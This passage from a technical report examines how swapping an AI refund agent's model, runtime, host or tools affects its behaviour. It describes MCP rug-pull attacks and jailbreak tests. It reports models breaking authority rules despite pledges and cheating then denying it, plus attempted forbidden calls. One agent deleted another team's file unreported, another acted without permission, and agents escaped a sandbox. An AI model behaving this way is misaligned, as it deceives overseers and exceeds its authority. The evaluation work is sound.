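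Wang and colleagues found that the runtime had a larger effect in their medical tasks. The model explained 58% of the variance in scores, the runtime 12%, the fit between particular models and runtimes another 12%, and repeated runs the remaining 18%. On questions about long patient histories, the runtime and its fit with the model together explained 40%. Their models were small or medium-sized and some of their runtimes were general assistants, whereas Liu and Han used mature coding products on the kind of work those products were built for. A refund workflow has more in common with the medical tasks, so the coding results offer the shop little reassurance. Liu and Han also measured whether the final code passed its tests, not whether the agent asked for approval along the way.

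Stronger models may lose less when the runtime changes. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7-Code on long research tasks in three runtime settings. The models ranked in the same order in every setting. Across settings, a model's best score from three attempts varied by at most 0.035 on the study's scale, while its average score varied by up to 0.055, with Kimi affected most. The average matters more for the shop because the agent normally handles a refund only once.

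The runtime may also be the part that changes most often. According to a study that Liu and Han cite, popular coding runtimes publish more than two releases a day. In the same study, 35 consecutive releases of one runtime were tested with a fixed model. Scores did not improve significantly, but token use nearly doubled. If an operator pins the model but lets the runtime update itself, much of the configuration can still change.

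### Why the same model differs between hosts

To serve an open model, a host has to do more than download its weights. It also has to choose the numerical precision of the calculations, convert conversations into the format the model expects, turn the model's text into tool calls, and distribute requests among its servers. Each of these steps can change the output.

Precision is the number of bits the host uses for each number. Quantization reduces it, for example from 16 bits to 4, which saves memory but rounds the weights. Rounding slightly changes the probabilities of the next words, and once one word differs, the rest of the answer can too. Hosts may also use different decoding settings, which control how randomly the model picks words. Moonshot AI reports in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that it traced many reports of anomalous benchmark scores for its Kimi models to wrong decoding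 settings. It then made its own service enforce the correct settings in thinking mode. Other faults, including errors from quantization, show up in long outputs but not in short tests.

The chat template is the code that joins the system's instructions, the user's messages and earlier tool results into a single text, with markers between them. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what can go wrong. vLLM is open-source software that many hosts use to run models. In its first test with Kimi K2, it produced only 218 valid tool calls on a set of 4,000 requests, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service. The model was the same, but three faults in the surrounding software broke most of the calls:

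- vLLM dropped a setting that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn. Without it, the model often continued the conversation as plain text and called no tool.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template printed the list's code into the model's input.
- The parser accepted only one format for the labels on tool calls. When the model used a slightly different one, the parser threw the whole call away.

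After fixes to the first two, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000, but 24% still failed validation. The model sometimes called tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but weren't offered in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model's output to the tools on offer. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. An operator who moved from Moonshot to a host running vLLM would have lost a code-enforced control, possibly without knowing the control existed.

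Moonshot regularly runs the same 4,000 requests through other companies' services. It measures the share of tool calls in a valid format, and how closely each host matches Moonshot's own service in when it calls a tool. The second measure is an F1 score, which combines missed calls and unnecessary ones. Moonshot's own service scored at least 82.7% against itself on repeated runs, so the company treats anything above 80% as normal variation. These are some of the results for one version of Kimi K2 in November 2025, from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*:

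| Host | Match in when to call a tool | Tool calls | Valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | Above 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| Together | Above 80% | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

Groq would have passed a check of the format alone, because all its calls were valid, but they came at different times from those on Moonshot's service. Good results with one model also didn't guarantee good results with the next. DeepInfra had 100% valid calls with this version but 86.9% with Kimi K2 Thinking, while AtlasCloud improved from 72.4% to 95.7%.

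Moonshot competes with these hosts, but it has published its test program and half of the test cases so that others can check its results. The hosts may have fixed their faults since the tests. The failure rates also depend on the requests. A shop that always offers its agent the same three tools would see few calls to tools it hadn't offered.

Closed models can have the same kinds of problem. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025. From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This initially affected 0.8% of requests, but after a routine load-balancing change on August 29, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour on August 31. On August 25, an error on one type of chip made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The same day, a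 code change removed a workaround for an earlier fault, in which calculations at different precisions gave different results for the most likely next word. The workaround had been hiding a compiler bug that could remove the most likely word from consideration.

The faults affected customers of the same model differently depending on the host. The routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud, and it affected less than 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults didn't reach either cloud. Even on Anthropic's own service, some customers were affected much more than others because the router tended to send follow-up requests to the same wrong server. A refund case that started on the wrong server would probably have stayed there.

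Anthropic's tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the results were too noisy. Customers who test a new host before switching can also miss bugs that appear only under sustained traffic or across different kinds of hardware. Alibaba, which runs about 100 models on shared software, met some bugs like this that functional tests did not reveal (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *RTP-LLM*). It therefore compares a model's outputs with those of a reference version, then gives the model a limited amount of live traffic before full release. The shop could similarly send a few refund cases to the new host while keeping the old one available.

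### Detecting a silent change

Operators who can't see the host's servers have to infer a change from the outputs. They can send the same prompts to two systems, or to one system at two times, and use a two-sample test to estimate whether both sets of answers could come from the same distribution. Such a test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change, and reducing one error usually increases the other unless the operator sends more requests.

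For open models, the operator can compare the host with a trusted copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes this approach. In one experiment, a growing share of requests was secretly sent to a 4-bit version of the model Gemma-2-9b-it. Honest hosts also differ from one another, so a test that looks for any difference will flag them too. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to tolerate these legitimate differences. It stayed within its false-alarm limit for all 26 honest services tested, and it could detect a different model behind 10% of the answers with a few hundred requests, which cost cents.

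A customer of a closed model has no trusted copy to compare it with, so they can only compare the service's current outputs with its earlier ones. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a cheap way to do this with a fixed set of prompts. They look for prompts where two possible first words are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can alter which word is more likely. To find them, they send random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, the setting at which the model varies its choices least, and keep those that give more than one answer. They then record how often each answer appears and send the same prompts again later to check for changes.

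Their analysis shows why this works. For small changes and many samples, the lowest possible rate of missed changes approaches

$$\Pr[Z \le Q_\alpha - d],$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable, $Q_\alpha$ is the threshold for a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, and $d$ is the effect of the change relative to the random variation in the answers. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the test misses 74% of changes when $d = 1$ but only 9% when $d = 3$. As the temperature approaches zero, $d$ goes to zero if one word is the clear favourite, and almost always goes to infinity if two words are exactly tied.

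Finding enough such prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests for most commercial services. Chauvin and colleagues applied the method to 131 endpoints and reported that it cost one-thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the outputs. Other methods use fingerprints, which are prompts designed to produce a recognizable answer from one model. Some of these methods need the model's internal values to construct the prompts, so they don't work for closed models. Others need word probabilities, which only some services provide.

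Partial faults are harder to catch. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, 200 randomly routed probes would have had a 20% chance of missing the faulty servers, and would most likely have reached them only once or twice. Routing that keeps a customer on the same server makes this worse, because all the shop's probes could go to a healthy server while its customers' cases go to a faulty one. Frequent testing also produces false alarms, and a daily test with a false-alarm rate of 1% would raise three or four a year.

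An alarm also doesn't show whether the change matters. New graphics chips or a different compiler can shift the probabilities without affecting any refunds. The sensible response is to rerun the regression suite, which costs more to run than the probes but measures what the shop cares about.

The cause of a change can be hard to establish, even when the change is large. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) used a pinned version of GPT-4o to judge an agent that was learning which prompting strategies to prefer. Liu measured how strongly preferences learned on one kind of task changed what the agent learned on another. In May 2026, the average effect across eight runs was 1.18, which is strong on this scale. In June, with the same protocol and model name, the effect was exactly zero in all eight runs.

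Liu infers that a silent model update is the only plausible explanation, but others seem at least as likely. The requests went through a reseller, which could have changed its own software or sent them to another model. When Liu repeated the experiment through a different intermediary on June 27, the strong effect came back. Liu describes this as a replication on the official service in one place but says in another that nobody attempted one. A software fault that kept the judge's verdicts from reaching the agent could also explain the eight results of exactly zero. Pinning the model name didn't guarantee the same results a month later, but the evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI changed the model.

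### A new tool behind the same function name

A replacement tool can have the same name and inputs as the old one but interpret those inputs differently. Suppose the shop moves to a new payment company whose refund function still takes an order number and an amount, but expects the amount in cents instead of dollars. For the broken $60 lamp, the agent requests a refund of 60, as it always has. The new tool sends the customer 60 cents and reports success, and the agent writes that the $60 refund is on its way. Unless the shop compares the payment records with the amounts it owes, it may not discover the error until the customer complains.

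Correcting the unit in the tool's description can create another problem. The agent would now request 6,000 for the lamp. If the shop's own software still requires approval for any number above 200, every refund over $2 will go to a supervisor, which is annoying but safe. The opposite change, from cents to dollars, would be dangerous, because a limit of 20,000 that used to mean $200 would now allow refunds of $20,000.

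Units are only one of the things that can differ:

| What differs | Old payment tool | New payment tool | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Refunds the item only | Adds the $9 delivery fee | The customer gets $69 |
| Repeated request | Recognizes it as the same refund | Pays again | A retry after a timeout costs $120 |
| Error message | "Supervisor approval needed" | "Declined" | The agent tries smaller amounts |
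| Side effect | None | Emails the customer | The customer gets two messages |
| Permission scope | Can issue refunds | Can also read customer records | The agent can reach more data |
| Description | "Issue a refund under the shop's policy" | "Resolve a customer's complaint" | The agent refunds when it should replace |

Ordinary software has many of these problems too. The last one is specific to agents, because the model uses a tool's description to decide when to call it. The model also uses error messages to decide what to do next. A test that calls the new function with correct inputs and checks that money moves would pass in every row of the table.

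Replacing a tool in the middle of a case can cause errors even when both versions work correctly. *Updating AI Agents safely in production* (van Dongen and Guardiani, 2026) gives the example of a fraud-detection agent whose tool rates transactions from 0 to 10. The tool returns an 8, which marks the transaction as highly suspicious. Before the model sees this result, the company installs a new version with a scale from 0 to 100. The model then reads the old result alongside the new tool description, takes the 8 as a score out of 100, and approves the transaction. Policy changes can have the same effect, for example when a supervisor's approval under the old rules counts as approval under the new ones.

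Their solution is to let every case finish on the version it started with and use the new version only for new cases. They work on Restate, a product that does this, but the approach doesn't require Restate. The old tool does have to remain available until those cases finish. That may be impossible if a case has been waiting weeks for a supervisor and the old vendor has already shut down its service.

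### Tool definitions that arrive at run time

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside services. The runtime requests a list of tools from the vendor's server and passes each tool's name, description and input format to the model. The operator doesn't have to write these definitions, but the vendor can change what the model reads without a new release by the operator. The protocol allows a server to notify the runtime that its list has changed, so the runtime may pick up a new definition during operation.

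If the new courier added a sentence asking for "the customer's contact details to speed up delivery", the shop's agent might start sending phone numbers the same day, even though nobody at the shop had edited the instructions. The vendor may mean no harm, but a rug-pull attack exploits the same mechanism.

The shop can protect itself by saving the tool definitions it tested and setting the runtime not to start if the server sends anything different. It could also keep its own copy of the descriptions and use only those. Both methods work for the text and the input format, but neither detects a change in what the tool does when its definition stays the same, such as a courier starting to charge for a service that used to be free. To catch such changes, the shop needs test cases that check what the tool did.

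### A model or host for each request

Some systems switch hosting providers many times a day. Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* explains how its agent platform, Agentforce, can switch from OpenAI to the same models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. If a single request fails, the software can retry it on Azure. If at least 40% of requests fail within 60 seconds, it sends all traffic to Azure, then returns to OpenAI after 20 minutes if OpenAI has recovered. When an answer is slow, the software sends a second request and uses whichever answer arrives first.

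This design changes the host but keeps the model, so it is less risky than failover to a different model. The two hosts may still differ in the ways described above. Salesforce also adjusts how much of the conversation it passes on after a switch, so the model's input can change too.

Other systems choose a different model for each request, usually to save money. Tetrate sells a router that does this, and some customers trust its automatic mode enough to stop caring which model they get. But Marshall reports that Tetrate's chief technology officer, Varun Talwar, said the company isn't yet "fully there" in knowing which model suits which task. Customers typically start with one team and extend the automatic mode only if the answers remain as good and costs fall. Sudhanshu Bist of the freelance marketplace Upwork was more cautious and would "probably stick to the existing model" in a production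 system.

Even rare switching can affect many cases, because each case needs several requests. If 5% of requests went to a backup at random and a refund took eight requests, 34% of refunds would involve the backup at least once. Real failures tend to cluster, so the shop would more likely use the backup for almost no refunds on a normal day and for nearly all of them during an outage, when staff are busiest.

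Switching models partway through a case can cause errors that neither model makes alone. vLLM's engineer traced some of Kimi K2's malformed tool calls to a conversation history containing labels in another system's format. The model copied that format, and the parser rejected the result. A refund that begins on another model and continues on Kimi K2 could fail in the same way, even if both models had passed every test when run alone from start to finish. An operator who uses failover therefore needs to test the main path, the backup path and a switch between them. The operator also needs to record which model and host handled each step, because otherwise nobody can tell which configuration caused a mistake.

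## Does an agent keep to its authority boundaries after a substitution?

The online shop can put its $200 refund limit in the agent's instructions or enforce it in the payment tool's code. A new model may follow the instruction less reliably than the old one, so the shop needs different evidence for boundaries set by instructions than for those enforced in code.

### Instructed boundaries under a new model

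In an experiment published in November 2026, Kang and colleagues gave the same instructions to three open-weight models from different developers, GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and measured how often each one followed the rules in its instructions under pressure. The 96 test items came from PACT, a benchmark of workplace compliance decisions, and covered one scenario in each of 12 regulated domains. Each scenario had eight versions, which combined four pressure conditions (none, urgency, an insistent manager, or an argument that the rule doesn't apply) with two kinds of instructions (the rules alone, or the rules plus an explicit order to comply).

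Every run had three turns. The experimenters first asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then presented the scenario with a list of possible actions, and finally challenged the model's choice. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated the strength of the pledge in the model's first answer from 1 to 5 and judged whether its final choice complied with the rules.

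Each model went through all the items under four conditions:

- Baseline: the model received a persona, that of a compliance-minded assistant, and three memories of refusing to cut corners.
- Reload: the model received the same material in a fresh session, which gives the replication variance.
- Naked: the model received no persona or memories, only the rules and its role in the scenario.
- Anchored: the model received the baseline material plus a note that its infrastructure had changed but its values had not.

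With five runs per item, this made 3 × 4 × 96 × 5 = 5,760 runs. In the baseline condition, Gemma made a compliant final choice in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Reloading the same model changed its rate by only 0.2 to 0.8 points, which was within chance for all three. Replacing the model had these effects:

| Replacement | Change in compliance (points) | 95% confidence interval |
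|---|---|---|
| GLM to Gemma | +3.3 | +0.7 to +6.2 |
| DeepSeek to Gemma | +2.5 | +0.1 to +5.3 |
| GLM to DeepSeek | +0.7 | −1.8 to +3.5 |

Reversing a replacement reverses the sign of its effect, so moving from Gemma to GLM would worsen the result by 3.3 points. The evidence for a difference between DeepSeek and Gemma is weak, because the interval only just excludes zero and Kang and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. They conclude that behaviour carried over between GLM and DeepSeek, but the interval for that pair extends to 3.5 points, so the true difference could be as large as the one they measured between GLM and Gemma. Two models that break the rules at similar rates may also do so in different cases.

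For the shop, these differences matter less than the fact that every model violated the authority boundary. The boundary allows no violations, so an instruction alone would have failed the shop's requirement even before anyone replaced the model. Suppose 200 customers a month claim more than $200 and argue when the agent mentions a supervisor. If the experiment's rates applied, the agent would make about 12 unapproved refunds a month with GLM and 6 with Gemma.

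The persona and memories also had a detectable effect only on Gemma, where they raised compliance by 5.8 points. Their effects on GLM (−0.2) and DeepSeek (+1.2) were indistinguishable from zero. Without them, Gemma would have had the lowest compliance rate of the three instead of the highest. An operator who had refined the persona and memories on Gemma would lose the benefit by moving to GLM, even with every file unchanged. The anchoring note, a reminder of the kind an operator might add after a swap, made no significant difference to any model.

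The experiment is limited evidence about agents because the models chose from a list and called no tools. All three were open models tested with a single persona, and models from OpenAI or Anthropic might respond differently to the same instructions.

### Why the model's own word is poor evidence

Asking a new model whether it will respect a limit may not reveal how often it will break it. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, all three models pledged strong compliance in 100% of runs, with average ratings between 4.90 and 4.98 out of 5, yet one broke the rules in 2.9% of runs and another in 6.2%. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a more specific question, such as one about the exact policy for a case, might have revealed more.

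An agent's pledge to keep to its refund limit is weak evidence that it will, because the model makes the pledge and the refund decision from different inputs. A model that firmly promises to keep to the limit when the shop asks about it can still issue a $350 refund when its context contains an angry customer's messages, a photograph of a broken television and several tool results.

Asking the model afterwards what it did has similar problems. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. When AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026).

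Even a refusal in the conversation doesn't show that the agent refrained from acting. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) compared what six models wrote with the tool calls they made. The models worked in simulated workplaces, had tools for tasks such as querying patient records, and received requests for forbidden data. Most requests used jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model break its rules. Each request came with one of three sets of standing instructions: neutral, with an added safety reminder, or with encouragement to use the tools. The table gives the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden call.

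| Model | Neutral | Safety reminder | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Even with the safety reminder, in 219 runs the model attempted a forbidden call and then refused the request in its final text. The problem was worst for GPT-5.2 when the instructions encouraged tool use. It refused in its text in 266 runs but attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them. A tester who read only the replies would have counted all 266 as safe, when only 55 were.

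Some of these models may have looked up the data and then withheld it. In 167 of the 219 runs, the model made a single forbidden call. Refusing after the call limits the harm if the call only reads data, but not if it issues a refund, because the customer already has the money by the time the agent writes that it cannot approve the claim.

The same sentence also affected models very differently. The safety reminder raised GPT-5.2's rate by 42 points, Claude's by 15 and DeepSeek's by 17. Encouraging tool use lowered the rate for five models and raised it for DeepSeek, mainly because DeepSeek made fewer calls of any kind. An operator can't assume that a reminder tested on one model will protect the workflow equally well after a swap.

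A model can also appear safer because it does less. Under neutral instructions, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one tool call, between 11% and 24% were safe for each of the six models. An agent that issues no refunds can't exceed its refund limit, so the shop should also check how many permitted refunds the new model completes. These rates come mostly from deliberate attacks on models from early 2026, and ordinary customers of a current model would trigger far fewer violations.

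### How much current models differ

The testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It covers 20 newer models and measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that this rate ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

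Cheating here includes exceeding authority, tampering with the scoring, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

Models from the same developer differ enough for a substitution between them to matter. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, so an operator whose failover switches from a newer Claude model to Opus 5 may be switching to an agent that takes more shortcuts. In October, Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the highest cheating rate on the list. The results include no matching figure for 3.7 Flash, so they don't show whether the redirect made behaviour worse.

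The tracker is more useful for ruling out a candidate than for approving one. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so differences of a few points mean little. A low average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show whether the model would ask the shop's supervisor about a $350 refund.

A newer model from the same developer can be worse at staying within its authority. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, describes two regressions from the previous model. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it was worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It went ahead with tasks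 without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe.

GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, so a comparison based only on completed tasks would have favoured the upgrade. OpenAI caught the problem before customers received the model, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. But OpenAI's tests couldn't cover each customer's own rules, so the shop's supervisor rule is still untested even when a model passes them.

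### Boundaries that software enforces

*From Prompts to Contracts* (Ahn and Kim, July 2026) tested whether code-enforced controls hold when the model changes. The agent in the study writes short investment briefings about Korean companies. Ordinary software chooses the permitted facts, attaches the source links, suggests follow-up questions and records how each answer was produced. The model writes only the answer. If the answer breaks the required format or rules, a template-based program writes a replacement.

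Ahn and Kim ran 30 questions three times on each of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), for a total of 270 runs. The software was responsible for meeting five requirements: a complete record, no internal data in the answer, working source links, suitable follow-up questions and no advice to buy or sell shares. All 270 runs met these requirements, but only 198 passed every check, because the other checks also depended on what the model wrote.

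| Model | Enforced checks passed | Valid output at first attempt | Every check passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90 of 90 | 74 | 62 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90 of 90 | 89 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 of 90 | 71 | 59 |

The failures included badly structured output, missing references to required facts and missing content. The models' results in the last column differed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). For each model, the number of runs with valid output at the first attempt was 12 higher than the number that passed every check. This suggests that the models differed mainly in how often they produced the required format, and that the remaining failures had more to do with the questions or the checks than with the model.

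The perfect score mainly shows that the software worked as designed. The model doesn't write the source links or follow-up questions, so replacing it could hardly affect them. To check that their tests could fail, Ahn and Kim made seven copies of a valid case and broke one requirement in each. The matching check caught every fault.

The paper's separate ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes, is better evidence that the code was necessary. It used Claude Sonnet 4 throughout and varied only how the system enforced the rules. Each version handled 90 ordinary runs and 30 runs with requests designed to cause a violation. Half of those requests were for a buy-or-sell verdict and a target price, and half were for internal identifiers and processing records.

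| Enforcement | Violations that reached the reader | Ordinary requests refused | Useful results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks in code, with a template answer as fallback | 0 | 0 | 120 of 120 |
| Rules in the prompt only | 30 | 0 | 120 of 120 |
| Separate filter that can redact or refuse | 0 | 4 | 88 of 120 |

With the full set of rules only in the prompt, all 30 provocative runs produced a violation, but none of the 90 ordinary runs did. Testing only ordinary requests would therefore have made the prompt look sufficient. A newer model might resist more of the provocative requests, but the operator would have to test it to find out.

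The separate filter also stopped every violation, but it refused 4 ordinary requests and blocked 28 of the 30 provocative ones outright. The number of cases an agent resolves depends partly on what happens after a control blocks an action. If the shop's payment tool rejects a $350 refund and the runtime then closes the case, the authority boundary has held but the customer gets no answer.

### Do code-enforced controls make revalidation unnecessary?

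There is a good argument that they do, at least for the limit in the code. Let $A$ be the set of actions that the boundary permits, including taking no action. Let $E$ be the control, which converts each model output $y$ into an action. If

$$E(y) \in A \quad \text{for every possible output } y,$$

then the workflow stays within the boundary whatever the model writes. A new model changes only which outputs reach the control. Testing whether it can get an unapproved $350 refund through the shop's payment tool would therefore add nothing.

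The argument holds only if the substitution leaves the control unchanged, every route to the action passes through the control, and the rule in the code matches the boundary the operator cares about. It also covers only the exact property that the code checks. For example, Ahn and Kim's agent blocks phrases such as "buy", "sell" and a target price. A sentence that recommends a share in other words might pass the check, and if the study used the same patterns to count violations, that sentence would be missing from the results too.

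The formula doesn't determine which permitted action the agent takes, and some permitted actions are harmful. A new model that is easier to persuade might pay $180 each to customers with no valid claim. If this happened in 1% of the shop's 10,000 monthly cases, it would cost $18,000 a month without breaching the $200 limit. Similarly, the agent that deleted another team's file may have had permission to delete files in the shared storage.

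Several permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden one. After the payment tool rejects a $350 refund, a model might pay $200 and then $150. The tool would accept both payments because it checks each one separately. Cartagena and Teixeira cite research in which attackers combined individually harmless tool calls into harmful sequences with a success rate above 90%. The shop could limit total refunds per order, but only if someone anticipates the problem.

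An operator may have relied on a habit of the old model without noticing, and so never made it a rule. For example, if the old model never changed a delivery address without asking the customer, the shop had no reason to require it to ask. The new model may change addresses without asking whenever this seems helpful, and no control will stop it.

Cartagena and Teixeira saw something similar in runs where users asked only for permitted data. Claude made no forbidden calls in 648 such runs, while DeepSeek made them in 14.2%. In one case, the user wanted to check a single logging setting. DeepSeek found it and then requested the entire configuration, which could have exposed passwords. The test detected this because somebody had written a rule against it. An operator who replaced Claude with DeepSeek might discover only afterwards that such a rule was missing. Allowing only listed actions would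 help with unexpected tools but would not stop the misuse of a listed one.

The condition that the control stays unchanged isn't met when the operator replaces the component that contains the control, such as an old runtime with an approval setting. The table below applies this to different places where the shop could put its $200 limit.

| Where the limit is | New model | New runtime | New payment tool |
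|---|---|---|---|
| Refund policy in the prompt | Retest behaviour | Retest behaviour | Retest behaviour |
| Approval setting in the runtime | Limit holds | Check that it exists | Check that it covers the new tool |
| Code in the payment tool | Limit holds | Limit holds for that tool | Check the new code |
| Separate service through which all payments pass | Limit holds | Check that no route avoids it | Check units and routing |

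A model may also act on the assumption that a control exists. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, Claude recognized a jailbreak and reasoned that it should not cooperate. It then decided to use its tools anyway and "let the access controls handle" permission, requesting four production credentials, including a database password. The controls blocked the requests in that run, but the calls would have succeeded without them. An agent that behaves this way becomes unsafe when it moves to a runtime that lacks the same controls.

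A more capable model may also find a way around a control. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped the closed environment that was meant to keep them offline and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Faisal recounts. An agent that can run its own code or browse the web has many more ways to do something like this than one with three narrow refund tools, so its operator should retest the control itself when moving to a stronger model.

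Code-enforced controls therefore reduce the need for revalidation but don't eliminate it. After a change of model, the shop can skip retesting the limit on single refunds, but it still has to test what the agent does with smaller refunds, repeated payments and its other tools.

### What evidence to collect

To compare the old and new versions, the operator needs records from the tools and controls themselves, not just the agent's description of its work.

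| Evidence | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted crossings | Every forbidden call the model proposes, counted before a control blocks it | A change in the model's behaviour |
| Completed crossings | Every forbidden action that took effect | A missing or faulty control |
| Approval requests | Missing requests, unnecessary requests, and the action each person approved | An agent that asks too rarely or too often |
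| Permission scopes | What the agent's accounts and credentials actually allow | Access that nobody intended to grant |
| Action logs | The proposed call, the control's decision, the executed call and its result | The point at which an error occurred |

Counting attempted crossings can reveal a change in the model's behavior that counting only completed ones would miss. Suppose the shop gives both models the same 500 difficult refund cases. The old model proposes 3 unapproved refunds above $200 and the new one proposes 40, but the payment tool blocks them all, so the authority boundary holds in both tests. The increase still shows that the new model follows the refund policy less closely, which could affect rules that exist only in the prompt. A later fault in the payment tool would also let more unapproved refunds through.

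The shop shouldn't expect the new model to stop attempting an action just because a control blocks it. Cartagena and Teixeira found no detectable difference in attempts between runs with and without blocking, although their test could have missed a reduction smaller than about 10 points. Blocking did reduce how often personal data reached the answer. Logging attempts without telling the model had no significant effect on its behaviour either, so an operator can record them this way without distorting the results.

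Testing should cover both missing and unnecessary approval requests. If the new model never requests approval, it may be exceeding its authority, and if it requests approval for every $60 lamp, it will overload the supervisors. The record should also link each approval to a specific action. If a supervisor approves a $250 refund and the agent then sends $350, the violation won't be visible in a log that records only "approved".

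Permission scopes are easiest to check in the payment company's system. The shop should look there at what the agent's account is allowed to do, because the runtime's settings may show narrower permissions. It can then test the controls without using a model. If it sends the payment tool an unapproved refund of $201, the refund should fail, while an unapproved refund of $200 should go through. Other useful tests are two $150 refunds on the same order, an expired approval and a payment through a different function. These tests take little time and are worth repeating after every change to the runtime or a tool.

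Action logs should come from the software that carries out each action. The model may have no record of a retry by the runtime, and its reports of its own actions may be wrong, as GPT-6.1 Astra's were. The shop can compare the log with the payment company's records to find refunds that appear in only one of them. Each entry should also identify the model, runtime and host.

The test cases should make it hard for the agent to stay within its authority, for example with a customer who threatens a bad review, a message that claims to come from a manager, or a claim just above the limit. The shop should also run the old version twice, as in Kang and colleagues' reload condition. Even if the test finds no violations, some chance of them remains in live use, and the size of that chance depends on the number of runs.

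The shop has to collect some of this evidence before the substitution. Once the vendor shuts down the old model, the shop can no longer measure how often that model attempts a forbidden refund or asks for approval. The shop should run the boundary cases on the old model and save the logs while it is still available.

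## Are privacy constraints preserved after a substitution?

A substitution can change what the refund agent discloses, for example if a new model gives the courier a phone number as well as the permitted order number and address. It can also change where customers' data goes. If the shop moves the same model to a cheaper host, the agent may write the same messages while the new host keeps a copy of every conversation for 30 days. Testing the agent can reveal the extra phone number, but the shop has to read contracts and check settings to learn about the copies.

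### What counts as a leak

Researchers who test what agents disclose mostly rely on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, under which information should be shared only in ways that fit the setting where someone provided it. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which is appropriate to share with a physician but not with a bank's loan officer. The shop therefore can't just list sensitive fields, because whether it should share one depends on the recipient. The courier, for instance, needs the customer's address, but the payment company doesn't.

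A tester needs a rule for every combination of fact and recipient. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPrivacyBench*, write these rules as a table with a row for each private fact and a column for each tool. Let $a_{p,t} = 1$ if tool $t$ needs fact $p$ for its purpose and 0 otherwise. Let $d_{p,k} = 1$ if fact $p$ appears in the agent's $k$-th tool call, which goes to tool $t_k$. The over-disclosure rate is then

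$$\frac{\sum_k \sum_p d_{p,k}\,(1 - a_{p,t_k})}{\sum_k \sum_p (1 - a_{p,t_k})}.$$

This is the number of times the agent sent a tool a fact it didn't need, divided by the number of chances it had to do so.

### How much models and runtimes differ

Early tests covered only part of an agent's work. In *PrivacyLens* (2024), a GPT-4 agent carried out each task up to the last step, and the other models wrote only the final action. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) had agents complete 246 whole tasks, such as commenting on a colleague's code, on working copies of websites. The agents also received chats or emails that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant private ones. The share of tasks in which they leaked private facts ranged from 10% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 46% (GPT-4o mini).

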